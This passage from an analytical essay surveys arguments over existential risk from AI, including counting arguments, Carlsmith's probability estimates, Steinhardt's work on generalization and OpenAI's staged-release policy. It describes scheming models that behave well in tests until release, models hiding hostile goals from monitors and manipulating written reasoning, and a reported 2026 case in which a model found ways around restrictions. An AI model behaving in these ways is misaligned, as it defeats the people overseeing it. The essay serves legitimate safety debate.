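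Garfinkel thought the arguments relied on fuzzy concepts, such as optimization power, and on toy thought experiments that he could not connect with how developers make AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, spends about ten pages on commands that sound harmless but lead to disaster when a machine takes them literally. Garfinkel could not see how developers would end up with such a machine. They might train it on examples of people responding to requests, or reward it for responses that people liked, and either way it would learn to take requests as people mean them. He has been largely right about language models, so the literal-minded machine was a poor forecast, although a machine can understand a request perfectly and still have other aims.

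Garfinkel still favoured more work on AI safety, but he was bothered that people were donating millions of dollars and changing careers because of arguments that hardly any sceptical expert had examined point by point.

### LeCun's turbojet

LeCun's objection is more sweeping, because he thinks nobody can usefully analyse the safety of a machine that has no design. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that at a press event in Paris that June, he compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes another version, set in 1920, in which he expects AI to become safe by repeated refinement, as cars and aeroplanes did. He also told TIME that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but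 designing a reliable one takes expertise.

TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. For example, the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until it split, which showed that metal fatigue had started cracks at openings in the cabin. Engineers could learn from these crashes because people outside the planes were still alive to study the wreckage. Yudkowsky and Soares say people would not have the same chance after losing control of a superhuman AI.

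The Comet also shows that only some predictions depend on knowing the design. Nobody in 1930 could have foreseen those cracks, so trying to prevent them on paper would have been a waste of time. But it was already possible to predict that an aircraft that lost all its engines over the Atlantic would have to come down, whatever kind of engines it had. LeCun's comparison is therefore a strong objection to detailed forecasts about AGI, but a weak one to the general claim that a very capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous.

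LeCun's own reassurances are also claims about a machine that nobody has designed. He told TIME that intelligence has no connection with wanting to take over, and gave orangutans as an example. He also said designers could hard-wire guardrails that a system could not break. He thought writing them would be somewhat like writing laws for people, but people regularly find loopholes in laws.

At the Paris event LeCun said that if people realize a system is unsafe, "you just don't build it". A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* thought the real dispute was over how much warning people will get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He did not expect anyone to release a system that plainly disobeyed its users,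 since it would be useless, but he worried about systems that are useful and pass their tests.

Carlsmith imagined scientists who create chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that brought them more of either. In a pandemic, many people will want to use them despite this risk, and anyone who refuses may fall behind a rival. Carlsmith did not think competition must lead people to take such risks. He suggested that regulation and legal liability may have kept safety standards up among drug companies, which also compete hard.

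LeCun maintains that AGI still has no design. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying that large language models are "simply not a path to human-level intelligence". If he is right, researchers can learn little about AGI by testing today's models, which also undermines much engineering-first safety work. Otherwise, engineers already have an early version to study and don't need to wait for a design.

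### Amodei on hidden assumptions

Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, criticizes the pessimists' case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. As he describes it, the pessimists argue that a model trained to achieve many kinds of goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, learns a general habit of seeking power because power helps with nearly all of them. The model would then treat the real world as one more task and take control from people.

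Amodei argues that pessimists mistake a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a neat explanation turns out to be false, especially when it concerns generalization across millions of training environments.

He thinks one of the most important hidden assumptions is that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He writes that Anthropic's research suggests something messier. Pretraining on human writing gives a model many humanlike motivations, or personas. Post-training seems mostly to select among these rather than create a new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

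Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, answered Amodei in Liron Shapira's podcast episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. He objected that Amodei was attacking people for calling doom inevitable when they did not. Stewart said that if he thought it was inevitable, he would relax, because nothing he did would matter. He put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at between 60% and 90%, and at probably over 90% if someone built it with current techniques. Most of his optimism came from the hope that nobody would. He also thought it was strange to demand proof, since the practical question is whether the risk is high enough to change course. MIRI's *The Problem* is also conditional, calling extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development.

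Stewart is right about the word "inevitable", and that part of Amodei's criticism is mistaken. But Amodei also denies that misalignment is even probable from first principles, which is a real disagreement with someone who puts its probability at over 90% with current techniques. An estimate that high leaves very little room for any important assumption to be wrong.

Yudkowsky has answered the criticism about a single goal in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He says he used machines with one goal only because they are easier to describe. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at 2 points and each staple at 3. Seizing a factory would let it make 1,000 of each and score 5,000, while leaving people in charge would let it make 10 of each and score 50. It would prefer to seize the factory, just as a machine that wanted only paperclips would,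 and adding a hundred similar goals would not change that. But if the machine also gave 10,000 points to leaving people in charge, that option would score 10,050 and the machine would choose it.

Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes no difference, but what the goals are matters a great deal, which is partly Amodei's point about humanlike motivations. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to lose its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally, as he says people do when they master a field. But a chess grandmaster may play close to optimal chess without having simpler values away from the board.

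Shapira himself replied that the danger does not depend on how training goes. He argued that any AI that can do superhuman work must be able to rank plans by their chance of success, and that the ranking is the same whatever the AI's personality. He compared this ability to a car's engine and the personality to its steering. The comparison partly supports Amodei's point, since the steering decides where the car goes. But it also shows why good steering is only limited reassurance, since a steering mistake would send the same powerful car somewhere else.

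Amodei himself accepts a milder argument, which is that models develop many strange behaviours, some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. An AI might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. He writes that nobody needs a specific story about how this happens, so his own case for worry is close to a black-box argument. His criticism is a reason to be less confident in the pessimists' conclusion, but he does not reject their way of reasoning altogether.

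### The charge that nobody can test the theory

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called the methods of Yudkowsky and Soares closer to theology than to science. They published the essay in November 2025 on the website of Mechanize, a company they founded that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims to automate all work. Mechanize would lose its business if governments halted AI development, as MIRI wants. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not refute them.

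Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs trained by methods like today's to have alien preferences. They treat friendly behaviour as poor evidence against this, because developers trained the models until they said friendly things. But they count bad behaviour as support, such as when Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues think every incident that Yudkowsky and Soares list looks human rather than alien.

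Probability theory limits how differently anyone can treat good and bad behaviour as evidence. Suppose someone gives an AI a 50% chance of having alien drives, and expects a certain kind of bad behaviour with probability 30% if its drives are alien and 10% if they are human. Seeing that behaviour should raise the probability of alien drives to 75%, and not seeing it should lower the probability to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.45), or about 44%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat good behaviour as weak evidence against their theory, but they cannot dismiss it entirely.

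Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. LessWrong user S.K. replied that no current model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. Hostile and friendly models would then both leave humanity alone. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that today's systems cannot provide the most important test.

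Barnett and colleagues also compare the suspicion that friendly chatbots hide murderous aims to the suspicion that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They consider both absurd without specific evidence. But people trust coworkers partly because they have a lifetime's experience with other people, and nobody has comparable experience with machines more capable than humans.

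Stewart, speaking of Amodei, said that theory and evidence can't be cleanly separated, because any forecast needs some theory of how past observations relate to the future. Barnett and colleagues also rely on such a theory when they expect developers to keep making AIs safer by releasing them and fixing the problems. This method depends on gradual progress, and tests on weaker systems cannot confirm that it will still work for a machine that could defeat us.

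People should trust Yudkowsky and Soares's theory less because it has had little chance to be proven wrong, though it could be true even if nobody can test it in time. This objection most weakens their strongest wording, such as their statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

### Evolution and gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but their descendants like ice cream and use contraception. Nobody watching early humans could easily have predicted either. They argue that training similarly selects AIs that score well, and that people cannot predict what those AIs will want once they have more power.

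Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can act only on the genome, whereas gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a neural network, adjusts every weight directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, which even at one bit each would hold 12,500 gigabytes, more than 16,000 times as much as the genome. Evolution could therefore specify only a small part of what ends up in an adult brain and had to leave the rest to development and learning. Barnett and colleagues compare this to training one program that then trains another, a process in which odd results would be unsurprising.

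These researchers think learning within a lifetime is a better comparison. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. objected that this pattern doesn't hold for extramarital sex, which people have even where their culture condemns it. Upbringing seems to predict what people call wrong better than what they do when tempted, and people need to predict what an AGI will do.

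Garfinkel suggested another difference. A chimpanzee cannot understand the idea of passing on its genes, so natural selection had to work through simpler desires, such as those for food and sex. Developers may not need such crude substitutes, because a language model already has some grasp of ideas like honesty and helpfulness when they begin to shape its behaviour.

But developers can control every weight without controlling the system's goals. Gradient descent changes the weights according to the model's score, which depends only on what the model does in training. Two sets of weights that behave the same way in training get the same score, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere have developed this worry under the name mesa-optimization, in which a system learns a goal of its own that leads to good behaviour in training but different behaviour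 in a new environment. Garfinkel admitted that he did not properly understand why people expected this to happen.

Given the argument about the genome, evolution cannot show that bad goals are almost certain, because it offers only one result, from a much cruder process than training. But it is still a real case in which selection for one thing produced minds that want other things, which is a reason to look for the same effect in trained models.

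### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that many goals could make an AI act friendly, and that most of them would lead to disaster if the AI pursued them hard. This is a counting argument, like Turner's theorem about staying switched on. The premise is that most possible minds have some property, and the conclusion is that the one people build probably will too.

Garfinkel tested this kind of reasoning on aeroplanes. Suppose an airliner has 100 windows, each of which can be open or closed. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations has every window closed. Anyone who predicted from this that airliners fly with open windows would be wrong, because manufacturers want the windows closed. Garfinkel concluded that a forecast about a technology has to consider how people make it. He expected AI developers to notice harmful behaviour fairly early and steer away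 from it. He also thought, though he said he was no expert on this, that small changes to a network's weights usually cause small changes in its behaviour.

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used a similar argument against the fear of scheming, which here means behaving well in training to gain power later. Their essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, relied on the point Turner made with addition problems, that trained networks would almost never generalize if counting arguments were sound. In one well-known test, networks label 10,000 new handwritten digits. Only one of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings is completely right, but ordinary networks get more than 99% of the labels right.

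Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the choices are "schemes" and "does not scheme", the principle gives scheming a probability of 50%. If someone lists a thousand goals and 990 of them lead to scheming, it gives 99%.

Carlsmith had offered a weaker version a few months earlier in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), and it is probably the best reply to them. He distinguished a strict counting argument, which depends on the relative number of schemers and non-schemers, from a hazier one that he preferred. In the hazier version, many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so without a good reason to think training will avoid them all, people should take scheming seriously. He put the probability of scheming at about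 25% for AIs that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

The objection defeats the strict argument, because the same method gives badly wrong answers where people can check it. It weakens the hazy argument less. Networks seem to generalize partly because training favours simple functions, and nobody has shown that a simple goal is likely to be a good one. But the hazy argument does not give a probability of scheming. Two people could accept all of it and one could put the chance at 2% and the other at 50%, depending on what they think training does.

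### Multiplying six probabilities

Carlsmith did try to put a number on the whole case. His 2022 report broke it into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true, and he multiplied their probabilities. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, for their own figures, which Carlsmith compared with his in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

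| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its own situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that only look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some released systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
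| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities for six premises, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, to get about 5%. But small errors in these estimates compound. If all of them except the last were 10 percentage points higher, the result would be 12%. If they were 10 points lower, it would be 1.8%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

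Critics worry that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises produces an estimate that is too low, a mistake they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so adding premises almost always lowers the product. For example, five premises at 90% each give 59%. Forecasters may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones.

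Treating safeguards as independent can greatly understate the chance that they all fail. Suppose society is equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and each of three safeguards has a 10% chance of failing if society handles AI well and a 70% chance if it handles AI badly. Each safeguard then has a 40% chance of failing overall, and multiplying these chances gives 0.4³ = 6.4%. The true chance that all three fail is half of 0.1³ plus half of 0.7³, which is 17.2%. It is higher because once one safeguard has failed, society is probably handling AI badly, which makes the other two more likely to fail.

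Carlsmith took the problem seriously and added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. But in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true at once. Other people divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, lists as a separate precondition that some AIs know whether they are in training or in use. The superforecasters' answers also depended on the method. When asked for the overall probability, they said 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the separate premises.

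Compounding error therefore makes any single estimate of the risk unreliable, but it does not show that the risk is small. It is more damaging to very high confidence that depends on a long chain of premises. For there to be a 90% chance that six premises are all true, their probabilities must average more than 98%. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this problem only if disaster does not require all six premises, for instance because several separate routes lead to it.

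In the table, the superforecasters' figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they were less optimistic than he was about the technical problem. Their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Part of this gap concerns values, since Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics. Most of the rest comes from the 5% probability they gave to a permanent loss of human power.

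On that premise, Carlsmith's report gives reasons for both hope and fear. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have mostly refrained from cloning humans, so a frightening AI failure might bring strict controls. But he feared that progress could be too fast for such a response, or that safer systems would cost more and lose out to riskier ones. He also thought a misaligned system might keep behaving well long after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of being caught.

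## Whether tests on current systems apply to more capable ones

Nobody in the dispute denies that researchers learn about today's systems by testing them, but the participants disagree about how much the results reveal about far more capable systems. Carlsmith feared that a misaligned system could keep behaving well until it had a good chance of seizing power. Such a system would pass the tests people gave it while it was weak. If test results reveal very little about far more capable systems, engineering-first safety work is worth much less.

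### Steinhardt's four claims

After defining the two approaches in early 2022, Steinhardt claimed that larger systems differ in kind from smaller ones, that new kinds of failure may appear suddenly, and that forecasts should draw on thought experiments as well as on current systems and people. But he also thought that experimental findings carry over further than the philosophy-first camp expects.

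The claim about size comes from physics. In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued in an essay called "More Is Different" that a large enough change in quantity can produce a new kind of behaviour. A little uranium does nothing much, but enough of it sustains a chain reaction. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, gave four examples from machine learning:

- Warren Weaver proposed translating by statistics in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, when storing millions of sentences had become practical. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.
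- Neural networks do worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce, and far better when both are plentiful. By about 2015 they were replacing translation systems that engineers had built by hand.
- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. On a standard measure of translation quality, the score rose from 5 to 25 between versions with 100 million and 400 million weights.
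- Some networks that learn small logic or mathematics problems get every training example right after 1,000 steps and almost every new example wrong. After about 100,000 steps they suddenly improve on new examples, and by a million they are nearly perfect. Researchers call this "grokking".

Engineers usually forecast by extending trends. Steinhardt gave four examples of trends breaking, dated to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He argued that such breaks are becoming more frequent, and that this trend makes pure extrapolation "self-defeating". He conceded that the list might reflect selection bias and recency bias. In the *Appendix* to the series he called extrapolating from four cases "pretty sketchy" and looked for support in other sciences, where he found such changes very common, especially in biology.

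Some changes also look sudden only because of what researchers measure. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 0.5% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%. Researchers who counted only finished tasks would think a new ability had appeared suddenly, but they could have predicted it by counting correct steps. Experiments can therefore help researchers anticipate a sudden change, but only if the researchers have worked out what to measure.

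Steinhardt argued that forecasters need thought experiments because the two usual guides to future AI, current systems and people, leave gaps. Current systems lack abilities that later ones will have. Comparing AI with people suggests some of these, such as using tools, learning a subject from one reading of a textbook and planning over months, but it can also lead forecasters to assume that AI will resemble people in other ways. As a third guide, he proposed imagining the AI as a perfect optimizer and asking what it would do. This approach correctly predicts that a language model will repeat popular falsehoods, because developers optimize it to produce likely text, which is not necessarily true. It is much less reliable on details. Early thought experiments featured a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas Steinhardt expected many systems of varying ability, and so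 far he has been right.

One reader pointed out that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden change came from experiments rather than philosophy. Steinhardt replied that he considered neither approach superior. He estimated that machine-learning researchers relied 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy when making predictions, and he recommended something closer to 50/50. He put himself at 70/30 and thought 30/70 was also reasonable, but he rejected both 95/5 and 5/95.

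In *Anchor Weights for ML* he was more specific, giving current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and economies 3, thought experiments 2, and humans only 0.3. A reader fairly objected that such weights mean little without a particular question, because a future system may resemble people in only some respects. Recent trends deserve nearly all the weight in predicting whether next year's model will write better code, but they are a poor guide to what a model would do with a kind of opportunity that no model has had.

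### How a failure could appear suddenly

In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt illustrated sudden failure with a thought experiment about scheming. He assumed that the model is a perfect optimizer with its own goal, and that training will change the model if it acts on that goal too early.

Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, and the model earns 1 point, by its own standard, in each round in which it pursues its own goal. If it does this in the first round, it earns 1 point and training then removes the goal. If it waits, it earns nothing for 100 rounds and 1 point in every round after that. Let γ be the value it places on a point in the next round relative to a point now. Waiting is then worth

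γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.96 this comes to about 0.4, so the model misbehaves at once and the developers see it. For γ = 0.97 it comes to about 1.6, so the model waits until after release to misbehave. A slightly more patient model would therefore look much better in testing but behave much worse after release.

Steinhardt at first thought the scenario was crazy, because it requires long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, which the models of 2022 did not have. He came to discount that reaction, since such abilities are useful for many tasks and could emerge as models grow. He still saw no clear reason why training would produce a model that maximizes any reward function, since most agents, including people, do not. He also thought that a model would probably learn what its developers want before it learned to make long plans, and that complicated stories about the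 future are almost always wrong. He ended up expecting something roughly like this failure but different in many details. He noted that the evidence available in 2022 pointed the other way, since larger models were coping better with unfamiliar inputs.

Steinhardt compared the problem to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago from layers of uranium. By Steinhardt's account, a pile of 56 layers would do nothing, while an unattended pile of 57 would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Fermi knew where the threshold was from theory and careful monitoring, and he had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. He ran the reactor at half a watt for several minutes and shut it down. Steinhardt wrote that AI researchers lack both Fermi's understanding and his instruments.

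The reactor example supports both camps. Fermi's measurements on a harmless pile applied to a dangerous one, but only because he knew from nuclear physics which quantity to measure and what would happen when it crossed a certain value. Someone without that theory could have found the pile safe after each of the first 56 layers and not known that the 57th would allow a self-sustaining chain reaction.

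### Findings that have carried over

Steinhardt's biggest disagreement with the philosophical camp was over how well experimental findings generalize to more capable systems. In 2013 researchers discovered that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. By 2022 the field had changed its methods at least twice, yet every network Steinhardt knew of still had this weakness, and training on altered images was still the main partial remedy. Researchers also found around 2016 that networks need fewer examples of a task if they have already trained on other data, and this continued to hold as models grew.

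Steinhardt also thought that networks usually do something sensible where their training leaves the answer open. He put them at about 8 on a scale from 0, for random behaviour, to 10, for exactly what people intended. A network trained only on American pictures might misread French street signs, but probably by ignoring the text or mistaking the sign for a similar American one. If only a few behaviours are natural for a network to learn, a little extra information may be enough to steer it to the right one. Steinhardt applied this to the worry that a model trained on human ratings will learn to fool the people who rate it. He thought that fooling people and doing what they want were both natural things to learn. He agreed that ratings alone could not help developers favour the second, but thought that tools for reading a model's internal workings could.

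His other evidence came from biology. Scientists known as the phage group studied viruses that infect bacteria, though some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them about larger organisms. The work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which made genetic engineering possible, and Jacques Monod later worked out in bacteria how cells switch genes on and off. Much of this applies to people, who have about 30 trillion cells. But the findings may have carried over because all life on Earth shares an ancestry, and one reader added that the phage group already knew a good deal about humans. Without that knowledge, they might have generalized too far, as aliens would if they studied only bacteria and concluded that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two.

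Steinhardt acknowledged limits to how far findings carry over. He wrote that if people already had a deceptive AI much more intelligent than themselves, they could not rely on measurements of it. He wanted to use experiments earlier, to prevent training from producing such an AI.

### The argument that people get one try

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the case Steinhardt hoped to avoid. They call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, while after it, the AI would succeed if it tried. People can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods must work after it on the first try.

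A reader's comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) quotes an analogy from the book's online resources. Someone who is thinking of making a colleague called Bob dictator of a country might first make him mock dictator of a town. But people in the town are watching Bob and can still beat him up, so his good conduct there reveals little about what he would do with an army. Likewise, the good conduct of an AI that cannot win a conflict reveals little about what it would do if it could. Its developers could try to make it believe that it can win, but they would need a theory of how it thinks to know whether the pretence has the same effect as a real opportunity, and they cannot test that theory safely. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the builders of space probes sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they could not reproduce on Earth, but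 argue that those engineers had strong theories, which AI developers lack.

Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will pass through many intermediate stages. They expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range as Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which could not take over the world either. They make the same point about genetically engineering cleverer humans. After enough generations, the engineered people could defeat everyone else, but other people would have had a long time to notice and correct problems. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it.

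Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, has a similar view. Different abilities pass the human level at different times, so he expects no single moment at which AI becomes superhuman. He also expects people to have better AI to defend themselves with at each stage. If developers fail at alignment, Barak expects accidents that grow in size long before one that could kill everyone, which would mean people had many chances to get alignment right and missed them all. He finds it very unlikely that successive models would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. His case is stronger because many copies of a model are in use. If 100 copies each tried something forbidden and each had an independent 1% chance of being caught, there would be a 63% chance of catching at least one.

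In a comment on Barak's post, Yudkowsky answered that gradual progress does not remove the gap between conditions where people can observe a failure and learn from it and conditions where "failure kills the observer". This is correct as far as it goes, so Barnett and colleagues are wrong to say the argument requires a sudden jump in ability. But another reader noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Two situations can differ in ways that don't affect whether a method works, so the existence of a gap does not show how likely a method is to fail when it crosses.

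In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a version of this worry. Suppose AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide a hostile goal, and AIs above a much higher level, Y, can take over. Researchers can then catch and study hostile AIs only below X, but their methods must still work at Y. The AIs they catch will also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide badly. Greenblatt thought researchers could probably study the problem in advance, but he also thought this could easily go wrong. Barak agreed that hidden scheming and collusion between AIs are among the hardest things to study.

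One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming doubted that accidents would give the warning Barak expects. As models get better at recognizing tests and developers train them harder on the failures they see, the rate of observed misbehaviour should fall towards zero even if the underlying problem remains, and developers would mistake this for progress.

Intermediate stages therefore help a great deal with failures that people can see, but much less with those a model has reason to hide. If X is close to Y, or if AIs never hide reliably, Barak is probably right. If X is far below Y, a long run of reassuring results would mean little. Neither side has measured X or Y. According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, among other questions, what happens before the first superhuman system.

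### OpenAI's defence of releasing in stages

In 2025 OpenAI based its safety policy on the view that AGI will develop gradually. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and says that people make the next system safe by learning from the present one, which releasing it helps them do. According to the document, the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could only practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2.

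OpenAI described this as treating safety as a science and "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". It cautioned that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones or for different training methods. It also said it might one day restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release only things the model had helped make.

In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, published by MIRI, Stewart first addressed the word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, even if that trend is extremely steep. OpenAI itself expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, with the change starting within a few years. Stewart thought this was hard to reconcile with a reassuring picture of gradual steps.

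Faster progress would give developers far fewer models to learn from for the same gain in capability, even if the trend were just as continuous. Barak cites a trend in which the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them, roughly quadruples every year. If a company releases four models a year at that pace, each will handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the last. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one. With four years of progress in one year, each of the four models would handle tasks four times as long as the last.

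Stewart also objected to OpenAI's argument that it had to learn by building because it could not predict every problem from theory. He thought that if a machine might cause human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait. He denied that waiting is unscientific, because observations already support some of the relevant theory. For instance, humans have had a decisive advantage over less intelligent animals for some 50,000 years, and nobody needs to build a more intelligent rival to check whether it would have a similar advantage over humans.

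Stewart's main complaint was about the burden of proof. He argued that a company with an unproven plan must show that the plan is safe, and that critics do not have to show that it is deadly. OpenAI hoped that more intelligent AI would help to align superintelligence, but admitted that this was "not yet proven". Such an AI has to be capable enough to solve a problem that people have not solved, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is itself misaligned. Nobody knows where those two levels of ability are, or which comes first.

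Governments already require the makers of drugs and aircraft to show that their products are safe, so Stewart's demand is familiar. But those makers do this mainly by testing the finished product under realistic conditions, which Yudkowsky and Soares say people cannot do with a superintelligence. If they are right, Stewart's standard amounts to a ban until someone has a strong theory. That may be the right policy, but the case for it depends on how much risk people should accept, and it provides no evidence about whether current alignment methods will work on more capable systems.

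### The evidence from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a case in which the company's tests did not carry over to a newer model. The internal model works alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

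OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained the model to do better. It also added a monitor that follows an entire session and can stop it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had not seen the model get round the safeguards in any serious way.

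OpenAI took this as support for releasing in stages. It is also a good example of what Barak describes, because people noticed a failure while its consequences were still small, and the repair seems to have worked. OpenAI also reports that when a model did better on evaluations based on real incidents, it behaved more safely in actual use. This is direct evidence that a well-chosen test can predict how a model behaves in actual use.

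But the pre-release tests failed in the way that Steinhardt and the philosophical camp would have expected. OpenAI had made its model more persistent, and this produced a different kind of failure, in which the model found another way to proceed when one was blocked. The repair is also limited as evidence, because the company tested its safeguards on the incidents that had inspired them, where they were most likely to succeed. And in at least one case the model openly described what it was doing, so these failures were on the visible side of Greenblatt's level X. OpenAI could fix them because it noticed them and because the model could not stop the company from pausing access.

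On 6 September, Pachocki drew a more cautious lesson, calling generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment because more intelligent models work on more abstract ideas in situations less like their training, and must keep to human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them. Developers have two main ways to train for this, and Pachocki sees a weakness in each. They can score a model's behaviour against written principles, which works well on average but depends on training having covered enough situations. Or they can draw on the good behaviour a model has already learned from human writing, but that behaviour may not survive further training on very hard objectives, because the model may learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

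Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, Pachocki argues that checking alignment methods by experiment is at present arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI has mainly done this by monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

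This admission is notable because Pachocki is chief scientist of a company that treats safety as a matter of learning from releases. He and Yudkowsky agree that the theory is missing and that a model's behaviour under supervision may not show how it will behave unsupervised. They disagree about what experiments can do in the meantime. Pachocki still expects them to justify careful further steps, and reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if tests become less reliable as models become more capable, the engineers' case will be weakest for the most capable models, where they most need it.

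The time between stages may be shrinking too. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record high in mid-August. Several teams had stopped holding troubleshooting office hours for researchers because AI agents now handle much of that work. People still set the priorities, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

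### Results that would favour each side

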